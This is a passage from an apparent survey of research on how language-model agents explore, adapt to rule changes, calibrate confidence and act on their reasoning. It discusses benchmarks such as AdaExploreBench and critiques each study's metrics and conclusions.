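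Regret also needs a new definition when the best option can change. *Dynamic regret*, which *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) uses, compares each choice with the best one at that moment:

R = Σₜ (μ*ₜ − μₜ)

Dynamic regret uses the earlier formula but lets the best option's average reward, μ*ₜ, change from round to round. Suppose that in the five-button game the red button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 for 50 rounds and 0.4 for the next 50, while the blue button does the reverse. An agent that presses red throughout earns 50 on average. No single button would have earned more, so its regret against the best fixed choice is 0. Its dynamic regret is 50 × 0.2 = 10, because it didn't switch to blue for the last 50 rounds.

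An agent can also recover from a change without detecting it, by always relying on its last few results. To test for this, Run and Ding suggest restoring the old conditions and checking whether the agent can reuse what it learned under them. They also propose *stale-context sensitivity*, the score with only valid records in the prompt minus the score when outdated records are added. If an agent scores 70 with valid records alone and 55 with both, its stale-context sensitivity is 15 points.

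### How AdaExploreBench works

*AdaExploreBench*, released in October 2026, combines exploration with *rule drift*, an unannounced change in the hidden rule that links actions to outcomes. In one of its 256 episodes, the agent supervises factory production. For each work order, it can keep the current sequence, resequence the work, authorise overtime or move the order to another line. Each order lists eight numbers, but the hidden rule uses only three of them to compute a score between −1 and 1. Higher scores favour stronger action.

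The agent knows the four families the rule could belong to, but not which one applies. Suppose the three relevant numbers, on a common scale and in order of priority, are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, each with a threshold of 0.

| Family | How the rule combines the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds them up, here with equal weights of 1 | 0.4 |
| Conjunctive | Takes the lowest, so every condition must hold | −0.3 |
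| Disjunctive | Takes the highest, so one condition is enough | 0.5 |
| Lexicographic | Takes the first that is clearly above or below its threshold | 0.2 |

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases, and the agent gains or loses utility with each choice. Before each batch, the agent may *probe* the environment by inventing up to 16 cases and seeing the utility of all four actions in each. Probes don't count towards the score, whereas the grid puzzle in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes agents for gathering information. The harness removes completed cases from the prompt but keeps the utilities earned and the agent's probes, so the agent has to learn the rule mainly by probing.

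After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule replaces one of the three relevant numbers and reverses the effect of another. In the main test, this changes the best action in half of the later cases.

The benchmark reports six metrics:

- exact accuracy, the share of cases in which the agent chose the best action
- calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit and scores random choice as zero
- unique probes, the number of different cases that the agent invented
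- re-probes, the number of earlier probes that it repeated after the change
- factor recognition, how well it identified the relevant numbers
- change recognition, how well it identified what changed

For the recognition metrics, the harness prompts the agent just before the change and again at the end to state which numbers matter and in which direction. It scores the answers against the truth using F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct items, FP incorrect ones and FN missing ones.

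GPT-6 Sol's run in the factory shows the difference between factor recognition and change recognition. When the environment changed, rising throughput began to call for stronger action instead of weaker, and the forecast of machine downtime replaced the expected repair time. GPT-6 Sol named all the relevant numbers correctly before and after the change, but still gave the old direction for throughput. Factor recognition doesn't include direction, so this error doesn't lower the score. Change recognition counts three changes (one number removed, one added and one whose direction reversed), and the agent found two of them, for an F1 of 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8.

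The agent already had the evidence it needed, because two of its probes after the change differed only in throughput, and the higher value made overtime more attractive. The agent then moved one order to another line for a utility of −0.33, when resequencing would have earned 0.5.

### An incomplete recovery

The best calibrated accuracy was 67.3%.

| Model | Exact accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | Unique probes | Re-probes | Factor recognition | Change recognition |
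|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 67.3% | 88.1 | 10.3 | 78.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.7% | 61.9% | 99.0 | 7.0 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58.0% | 52.9% | 113.4 | 16.0 | 78.1% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.0% | 37.7% | 42.2 | 5.5 | 65.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.5% | 35.1% | 22.8 | 0.7 | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38.0% | 20.6% | 12.5 | 0.1 | 53.2% | 10.3% |
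| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.2% | 12.3% | 7.8 | 1.0 | 39.4% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 8.1% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 52.5% | 6.3% |

Six models had learned enough before the change for their accuracy to fall after it. In the first batch after the change, their calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points. Much of that loss was avoidable in principle, because the agents could probe the new rule before answering that batch. Repeating a few well-chosen old probes before each batch would have revealed the change before they answered any questions under the new rule.

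In the last two batches, the six models were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change. They had five to seven batches to recover, about as many as they had originally needed to reach that level, so lack of time explains at most part of the gap.

In 36.3% of episodes, the agent gave an identical description of the rule before the change and at the end. Agents identified 33.5% of the replacements but only 10.8% of the reversals. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a reversal counts as identified only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change.

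The paper concludes that the ability to adapt separates strong models from weak ones more clearly than the amount of exploration does. Its figures give little support for this, because unique probes and change recognition have the same rank correlation with calibrated accuracy (0.905) across the eight models.

### What the ablations isolate

The researchers changed one part of the test at a time to find the cause of the failures. They ran these versions on seven of the models, excluding Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model.

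| Version | Difference from the main test | Change in calibrated accuracy | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | – | – | 22.6% |
| Stationary | The rule never changes | +5.3 points | – |
| Evidence given | Completed cases stay in the prompt | +10.3 points | 20.7% |
| Forced probing | The agent must probe before every batch | −1.4 points | 26.1% |

Comparing results with the stationary version shows how much rule drift lowers scores. Without drift, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14.7 points higher and Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.9 points higher, but the two weakest models gained less than one point because they barely learned the rule even when it stayed the same.

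Forced probing tests whether agents explore too little. Across all seven models, probes rose from 43.2 to 63.3, but calibrated accuracy changed by −1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, so more probing didn't help on average. GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points. The paper reports that probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8 and accuracy changed by −2.0 points, but each of those two comparisons leaves out a different model.

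Supplying evidence helped six of the seven models. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, cut its probes from 42 to 17, almost stopped re-probing and scored 3.9 points lower, perhaps because it relied on cases from before the change.

The researchers infer that agents choose uninformative probes. This is plausible but indirect, because they didn't measure how informative each probe was, and the supplied cases closely resemble the ones the agent has to answer next. The recognition scores also complicate the explanation. Forced probing made the agents slightly better at identifying what had changed but didn't improve their choices. Supplied evidence improved their choices but not their recognition, so a better score after a change doesn't prove that the agent noticed the change.

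### Whether re-checking reveals the change

Models that re-probed more also recognised more changes, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the eight models. But an agent can repeat only the probes it has already made. An agent that made 60 probes before the change and repeated 12 has more re-probes than one that made 10 and repeated 2, though both repeated a fifth. When the researchers divided re-probes by the number of earlier probes, the correlation fell to 0.45 and was no longer significant.

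Much of the apparent benefit of re-checking may therefore come from how much a model explores overall. But with only eight models, a correlation of 0.45 does not rule out a real link. Comparisons between episodes of the same model are better evidence, and in these the correlation fell only from 0.37 to 0.28 and stayed significant. Causation could still run in either direction, since an agent may repeat old probes because it has already detected signs of a change.

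### When to hold to the old rule

AdaExploreBench's probes have no random noise, so if a repeated probe gives a different result, the rule must have changed. Most real feedback is noisy. Suppose a fare-search service works 90% of the time, but a system change would reduce that to 10%. The change has a 2% chance of happening before each search. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) calls this chance the *hazard*, and a constant hazard of 2% means one change every 50 searches on average.

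Now one search fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the service has changed is

P(change | failure) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

The failure is probably bad luck. If another service works 60% of the time, the agent should stay with the old one, which still has about a 76% chance of working on the next search. A second failure in a row raises the probability of a change to 0.65 and lowers the old service's chance of working to about 37%, so the agent should switch. If the old service had previously worked 99.9% of the time, a single failure would have raised the probability of a change to about 0.95.

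Revision can also be gradual. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a similar calculation to model how people predict a number that occasionally jumps. The model moves its prediction towards each new result by a fraction α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ, where Ω is the probability of a change and τ is the relative uncertainty of the old estimate. With Ω = 0.16 and τ = 0.1, the prediction moves about a quarter of the way to the new result.

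People adjust to the kind of surprise they face. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, participants placed a shield to block cannonballs. They moved it a long way after an extreme shot when such shots meant the cannon had turned, but not when the shots were isolated accidents. In *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning*, participants tended to switch targets after errors of any size in an unstable setting, but only after large errors in a noisy one.

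Counting how often an agent switches after a surprise measures adaptability only if the researcher also knows how noisy the results are and how often the rule changes. Models can revise too much as well as too little. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave a language model advice that contradicted its answer. When the model could not see that answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

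### Tools that stop working

A fair test of adaptability needs a control in which nothing changes, because an agent may choose badly even in a stable environment. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) includes such a control in a scheduling task with three groups of interchangeable tools, where only one group works at any time. At certain points, Ye copied the session and continued it in several ways. In one copy the same group kept working, and in another a group that had never worked before replaced it without notice. The table shows the share of tool calls that went to the working group and the share of turns in which the agent completed the task.

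| Model | No change: share of calls | Completed | New group: share of calls | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.86 | 94% | 0.40 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 80% | 0.23 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 98% | 0.25 | 87% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.17 | 60% |

After the change, GPT-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls to the working group but still completed 87% of turns, because it usually called several groups at once. It did this even when nothing had changed. DeepSeek tended to keep calling one group, which worked well until that group failed. Whether calling several groups is a fault depends on the resources extra calls use.

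Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. Ye's overall measure multiplies together the shares of calls from each stretch after a change. On this measure, GPT-5.5 improved from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models hardly improved. The instruction suits this test because the test's tools never fail by chance. With the fare-search service above, the same instruction would make an agent abandon a working service after one search in ten.

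*EvoBelief* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its agent tests its own rules about a grid world and replaces those that stop working. Requiring independent confirmation before the agent acted on a new rule made little difference, and the researchers point out that the same action always has the same result in this world. The extra caution might have helped in a noisier world.

### Reversals, costs and opponents

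When several facts change together, an agent can revise all of them after one error. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and models four nonsense words, each with a correct response of left or right. At unannounced points, all four answers reversed. An agent that learns each word separately makes four errors, whereas one that knows the answers reverse together can get the other three words right after the first error.

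In sessions that showed this kind of inference, accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a reversal, as expected, and rose on the second to about 80% for models and over 90% for people. The researchers selected these sessions by their accuracy on that second trial, which makes the recovery less impressive. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were rarer among models than among people, and more common in larger open-weight models than in smaller ones.

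Card-sorting tests, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, have given conflicting results. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested was much less accurate than people and failed to infer the rule from feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models identified the correct rule faster than people and followed it about as consistently. The studies differed in more than the models they tested, so neither result supports a general claim about language models.

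*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) changed conditions while agents planned a trip using tools that each had a price. The agent had to find the cheapest sequence of tool calls. When prices changed without notice, the share of GPT-5's plans that were the cheapest possible fell by about 20 percentage points from a nearly perfect level, and it was 34.91% in the hardest such setting. Agents were told when a tool was banned, and these bans hurt performance less even though they changed the best plan more. The researchers suggest that unannounced changes are harder because agents must first detect them. But new prices also require agents to recalculate every plan, so announcing the same price change to some of the agents would be a cleaner test.

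An agent may see no sign of a change that improves an option it no longer uses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that once one option was clearly better, models chose it heavily and rarely re-checked the other. This avoids losing reward in a fixed game, but if the neglected option improved, the agent's results would not change.

Opponents in a game can change too, though many tests keep them fixed. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) measured whether three small models came closer to the best reply to an opponent as they played more hands of poker and similar games. All 30 readings were inconclusive. Even a clear improvement would have shown only learning, not adaptation to a changing opponent, because the opponents never changed their strategies.

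*From Player to Master* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train how an agent updates its memory, then had the agent play five games against one opponent and five against another. In poker, the agent scored 3.26 against the second opponent, compared with 2.03 when it played that opponent without the earlier games. The earlier games evidently helped rather than misled the agent, but it may simply have learned more about poker in general, so the score doesn't establish that it detected the change of opponent.

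## Reasoning, confidence and the action taken

On *AdaExploreBench*, extra evidence improved agents' choices without improving their descriptions of the rule. Agents also sometimes reason correctly but take the wrong action. For example, the booking agent might work out that the non-refundable ticket is cheaper on average, but then send the payment tool the code for the refundable fare. A grader who read only its reasoning would give it full marks, even though the traveller got the wrong ticket.

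### Four parts of a decision

A decision like this one has at least four parts, and each can fail while the others work.

| Part | A failure in the booking | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Forming beliefs | The agent takes a 10% chance of cancelling for 40% | How far beliefs move with new evidence |
| Judging certainty | It treats a guess about the traveller's plans as a fact | Calibration, Brier score |
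| Comparing options | It leaves the refund out of the average | Agreement with a reference choice |
| Carrying out the choice | It pays for the other ticket | Knowing-doing gap |

A typical reasoning question supplies all the relevant facts, has one correct answer and ends when the model responds. Accuracy on such questions therefore mainly measures how well the model compares options. It can't measure whether an agent would gather the facts by itself, trust them to the right degree, stop searching in time or act on its own conclusion.

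### The knowing-doing gap

The *knowing-doing gap* is the difference between how often an agent states the right choice and how often it makes that choice. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap and two other failures in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. In most tests, the models played 64 ten-button games of 50 rounds each.

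The researchers measured greediness by the share of buttons that a model tried at least once. On average, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The share barely rose after the first ten rounds, so the models weren't just exploring slowly.

*Frequency bias* is the tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the record, even if its rewards were low. To measure it, the researchers generated records of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases and the 27B model in 14%. The larger model mostly avoided this bias but still tended to choose greedily.

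To measure the knowing-doing gap, Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the correct button the highest score. The table shows percentages of all steps.

| Calculation | Chose the best button | Chose the best button already tried | Chose another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
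| Correct | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| Incorrect | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The model identified the right button in 90.3% of steps but pressed it in only 22.2%. The paper's text gives 87% for correct calculations, which doesn't match its own breakdown, but the gap is large either way. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the right button 24% of the time and the best button it had already tried 64% of the time.

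These errors are less varied than they appear from the numbers. UCB tries every button once before comparing them, so the best button overall and the best one already tried can differ only while some button remains untried. In the 58.1% of steps, the model should have pressed a new button but returned to a familiar one. A single tendency to avoid untried buttons can produce dozens of such errors in one game. The result is good evidence of a gap in exploration, but it doesn't show that the model would also ignore its own calculations when choosing between two known fares.

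### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and training increased the likelihood of reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. Regret on new games fell for both models. With ten buttons, the 2B model's coverage fell at first but ended 12% higher. When the record repeated a button at most ten times, the share of choices copying the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but the bias toward copying remained strong in records with many repetitions.

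These gains depended on written reasoning. The 2B model trained without it barely matched the untrained model that used it. Doubling the reasoning allowance from 256 to 512 tokens raised the 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model. Training also helped at noughts and crosses, where the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 (a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1).

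A simpler change, an extra reward for pressing an untried button, raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Making the agent try every button once at the start also improved results greatly, which suggests that the models compared buttons fairly well once they had the evidence. Models fine-tuned on records of UCB's choices had about the same regret as UCB.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their main text doesn't establish this directly, because it reports the gap only for the 27B model and the effects of training only for the two smaller ones. Lower regret and wider coverage are consistent with a narrower gap, but a model could also achieve both by calculating better.

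### Intending to explore

Newer models can fail in a different way. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments for seven problems, such as improving a protein and finding a good catalyst. Existing measurements covered most of the possible experiments, so a program could look up each result. In one problem, the models chose a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature for a reaction. A model could test five of the 1,728 combinations in each of ten rounds.

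The researchers measured exploration in three ways, each relative to a random choice among the remaining experiments:

- *novelty*, the share of components that differ from the most similar past experiment
- *rarity*, how uncommon the chosen components are among past experiments
- *coverage gain*, the share of all available component values that a batch uses for the first time

Suppose a model repeats an earlier reaction with a solvent it has never used. One of the five components differs, so the novelty is 0.2 before the comparison with random choice. The five components have 26 possible values in total, so the coverage gain is 1/26, or about 4%.

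Another model, GPT-5-mini, analyzed the reasoning (the *trace*) that each model wrote before choosing. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of traces. GPT-5-mini also rated how strongly each trace expressed an intent to explore, from 0 to 1. This rating had no correlation with novelty or rarity and only a weak positive one with coverage gain, even after the researchers allowed for exploration being easier in early rounds. When they gave the models a statistical tool that predicted the result of each possible experiment and reported how uncertain each prediction was, all three correlations were positive.

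Akke and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In an *intention-action gap*, an agent says it will explore but does something else. In an *intention-ability gap*, it does what it said, but the action yields little new information. They argue for the second. Of the exploratory ideas in the traces, 94% mentioned at least one component value that the model then tested. This standard is lenient, since a batch of five experiments contains many values. But the models tested most of the values they meant to explore and only about 10% to 25% of those they meant to avoid, so the traces were at least partly related to their actions. However, the new experiments stayed close to old ones, as in the example with the solvent.

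The two gaps call for different remedies. If an agent can explore but doesn't, an instruction or a reward may be enough. Here, adding one sentence that asked the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty had no significant effect on any of the three measures. Removing the list of past results from the prompt, while the tool could still learn from them, had a much larger effect. The models then favoured uncertain experiments about as much as Thompson sampling does. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models stick too closely to the examples in the prompt, a tendency the paper calls *context-stickiness*. However, more exploration didn't reliably lead to better experiments, and no setup clearly beat the average of the standard statistical methods.

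The researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning wouldn't close an ability gap, but they didn't train any models to test this. One of their cases looks more like an intention-action gap than an ability gap. In the reaction above, the best ligand was the little-known CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target" and then didn't choose it. With the real chemical names, it chose CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its selections and the much more widely cited X-Phos in 63.3%. When meaningless labels replaced all the names, it chose CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its selections.

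### Reading intent from a trace

The case for an intention-ability gap depends on how well GPT-5-mini recognises intent. On 447 traces, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.83 with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.71 with Qwen3-8B's. Its ratings also tended to be higher when a separate analysis of the same traces found more exploratory ideas, though that correlation was only 0.24.

Agreement between judges shows that they interpret the text in similar ways, but it can't show that the text describes what caused the choice. A model could write about exploring out of habit and pick its experiments by some other process, so the researchers go beyond their evidence when they describe the models' intent as sincere. A trace may also list the chosen experiments, which could let a judge infer the intent from the action. But that would tend to raise the correlation between intent and exploration,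 so it can't explain a correlation near zero.

A more plausible problem is that nearly all traces mention exploring. If the ratings vary little, even an accurate judge would produce only weak correlations. The experiments with the tool and the missing history are better evidence than the ratings because they changed the models' behavior, which the researchers could measure without reading a trace.

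### Beliefs that move too far

Akke and colleagues also tested how the models formed beliefs. They had GPT-5-mini estimate, from each trace, the probability the model assigned to each component value being part of the best experiment. They then compared *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities, with *uncertainty*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

Suppose an agent thinks two solvents are equally likely to be the best, and a new result changes its beliefs to 80% and 20%. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in belief, is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Uncertainty also falls by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.32. If the next result returns the beliefs to 50% each, total movement rises to 0.36, but uncertainty returns to 0.50. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can have a reversal like this, but on average its movement equals its reduction in uncertainty.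 An agent whose beliefs regularly move more than that is overreacting to new evidence.

This test has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the best experiment. All five models overreacted in all six problems where the researchers could apply it, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones. Errors in measuring the models' beliefs also add movement, so the researchers corrected for them. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent had an excess movement of 0.024 before the correction and about 0 after.

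### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the bookings it gives a 70% chance of going through, about 70% should go through. The *expected calibration error* sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual frequency, weighted by group size. The *Brier score* instead averages the squared error of each prediction:

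Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three agents predict whether each of 20 bookings will go through, and 14 do.

| Agent | Predictions | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for ten bookings (9 go through), 50% for the other ten (5 go through) | 0 | 0.17 |
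| C | 99% every time | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so they have the same calibration error, but B is more useful because it can tell safe bookings from doubtful ones. B's better Brier score reflects this. C is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

A Brier score needs a clearly defined event. Akke and colleagues report Brier scores of about 0.30 for the beliefs in the traces and take this as a sign of overconfidence in the models, the judge or both. But they scored beliefs about which value was *best* against whether each value was in the *top third*. An agent that is correctly certain which of twelve ligands is best would give the other three ligands in the top third a probability of 0, and so get a Brier score of 3/12 = 0.25. A poor score on this test is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

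### The value of one more observation

Calibration matters for action because an agent has to decide whether it knows enough. For a single choice, the net value of an observation is the value of its information minus its cost:

net value = E[maxₐ EU(a | h, o)] − maxₐ EU(a | h) − cost

where E averages over the possible observations o. In the ticket example, the agent's best choice without asking costs $300. If the traveller could say for certain whether the trip will go ahead, the agent would buy the $300 ticket in 90% of cases and the refundable one in the other 10%, for an average of $270. The answer is worth $30, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs the traveller less than that. If the chance of cancelling were only 0.5%, the answer would be worth $1.50 and the agent should probably just book.

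*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether agents make this trade-off. In one task, a model can answer a factual question directly or look up the answer first. Looking it up multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number below 1. If the model's chance of being right is p without looking it up and q after doing so, it should look it up when γq ≥ p. With γ = 0.75 and q = 0.8, the model should look up the answer when p is 0.6 or less.

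A badly calibrated model applies this rule to the wrong probability. If it is right 35% of the time but its confidence is 95%, it will skip a look-up that would have raised its expected reward from 0.35 to 0.60. On PopQA, a set of questions about less familiar subjects, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the actual success rate, which reduced the error to 0.029. They then put the corrected probability in the prompt.

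In a second task, the agent has to load a data file without knowing three details of its format. It can test one detail at a time, with a penalty for each test, or guess the details and run its code. A small program guessed each detail from the file name and was right about 67% of the time. If its three guesses were independent, all three would be right only about 30% of the time, so the agent has to weigh the penalty for testing against the penalty for a failed run.

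In both tasks, agents that received the probabilities balanced cost and success better than agents that didn't, including agents trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the agents' weakness was judging certainty rather than comparing options. The method needs past cases to estimate the probabilities, so it may help less with an unfamiliar kind of task.

In the third, simpler task, one of several boxes contains a prize, and each check of a box multiplies the reward by γ. The paper's main text recommends choosing a box if its probability exceeds γ and otherwise checking the most likely one. The first part of this policy is correct because checking can never earn more than γ. Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow the policy when given each box's probability.

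The second half of the rule can fail with three or more boxes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.6. Choosing the first box immediately earns 0.5 on average. Checking it first earns 0.6 if the prize is there. If it isn't, the agent's best move is to check one of the other two boxes, which earns 0.6² = 0.36. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48, so the agent should choose the first box immediately, but anyone grading agents against this rule would mark that choice as a mistake.

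### Declining to answer

An agent can also decide not to answer or act. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0. If the agent's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − c(1 − p) on average, so the agent should answer only if p is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point and 80% if it loses 4.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of both factual knowledge and the ability to recognise gaps in it, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm behind it, Artificial Analysis, released a revised version with 3,000 questions in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

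incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate differs from both the share of all questions it got wrong and the share of its answers that were wrong.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort on the old version. On the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

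A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are less reliable. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable got about 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 12/21, or 57%, of the questions it didn't answer correctly, though rounding means the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. A model that answered 40% of questions correctly and 6% wrongly, and declined the rest, would have a rate of only 6/60, or 10%. Yet when either model gave an answer, it would be wrong about 13% of the time.

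The hallucination rate can penalise sensible decisions. An agent with a 60% chance on every question maximises its net score by answering them all, which earns +20 on average, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. A wrong answer may also come from a confident false belief rather than a guess. To test whether a model declines at the right times, researchers would have to compare its confidence with the penalty for an error on each question. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does, however, specify that the firm's overall index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

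### Scoring one choice at a time

Research agents usually face more complex choices than whether to answer or decline, such as whether their evidence is sufficient, which experiment to run next or whether to abandon a direction. These choices are often buried in pages of text. *Decision-Centric Research* makes each one separately measurable by fixing in advance the alternatives, the criterion for a correct answer and the evidence available at that point. For a decision about direction, the alternatives are to continue, modify, branch or abandon. The evidence is a structured record of the project, including its hypotheses, methods, experiments and claims.

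The researchers define 24 types of decision and test ten of them with 2,000 artificial cases, using programmed rules to determine the correct answers. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on such cases, chose correctly 89.4% of the time in a research field it hadn't seen in training. An identical model that received the questions without the project records reached 27.8%, so most of the first model's success depended on using those records.

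The model also gives a probability for every alternative, which allows it to return a short list instead of one answer or none. Suppose it gives 55% to continuing, 35% to modifying, 7% to branching and 3% to abandoning. If the cut-off is 10%, it returns the first two, and a person or a stronger model could then make the final choice. The researchers set the cut-offs on separate cases, aiming for lists that contain the correct answer 95% of the time. On the test cases, the lists contained it 97.1% of the time and averaged 1.5 alternatives. Without the project records, the model needed an average of 3.6 alternatives per list for similar coverage.

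Probabilities were less useful for some decisions than for others. In an earlier version with three types of decision, a 1.7B model judged whether evidence was sufficient with 86% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.089. Stating 86% every time would have scored 0.120, so the model's confidence helped to identify its errors. When choosing the next action, it had 60% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.286. Stating 60% every time would have scored 0.240, so its confidence in each case was less useful than a fixed estimate.

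The large general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received the same records and chose correctly only 36.4% of the time. The far smaller model had learned the programmed rules from examples and DeepSeek had not, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek makes worse research decisions. The rules may also be debatable. An independent model judged 60 cases from the earlier version without seeing the answers and agreed with the rules in 15, about as often as chance would predict. The test defines the alternatives and the evidence well, but a high score shows agreement with its rules, which may differ from good scientific judgement.

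## Preferences and risk attitudes

Accuracy and regret don't apply when no choice is objectively correct, as when the traveller hasn't said whether a refundable ticket is worth an extra $40. A series of such choices can still show whether the agent's choices fit any one set of preferences (*coherence*) and what those preferences are (*content*), such as how much the agent would pay to avoid a risk. It helps to test coherence first, because an estimate of an agent's caution means little if the agent's choices depend on the wording of the options.

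### Cycles and framing

The simplest kind of incoherence is a *preference cycle*. Suppose an agent prefers a morning flight to a noon flight, the noon flight to an evening flight, and the evening flight to the morning one. If it pays $5 for each swap to a flight it prefers, three swaps leave it with its original ticket and $15 less.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the task they chose. It measured the probability that a model's choices among three randomly selected tasks form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. More capable models produced fewer cycles.

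A preference cycle in pooled results doesn't prove that any single run was incoherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it ranks three flights A > B > C in a third of its runs, B > C > A in another third, and C > A > B in the rest. In the pooled results, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of runs.

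Another test of coherence describes the same gamble as a gain and as a loss. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios with 600 units at risk. In the gain wording of one scenario, a model could save 200 of 600 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. In the loss wording, 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. The table shows how often four of the models chose the safe option, and how much the gap between wordings changed when the models could first read four cards with further details.

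| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap (points) | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

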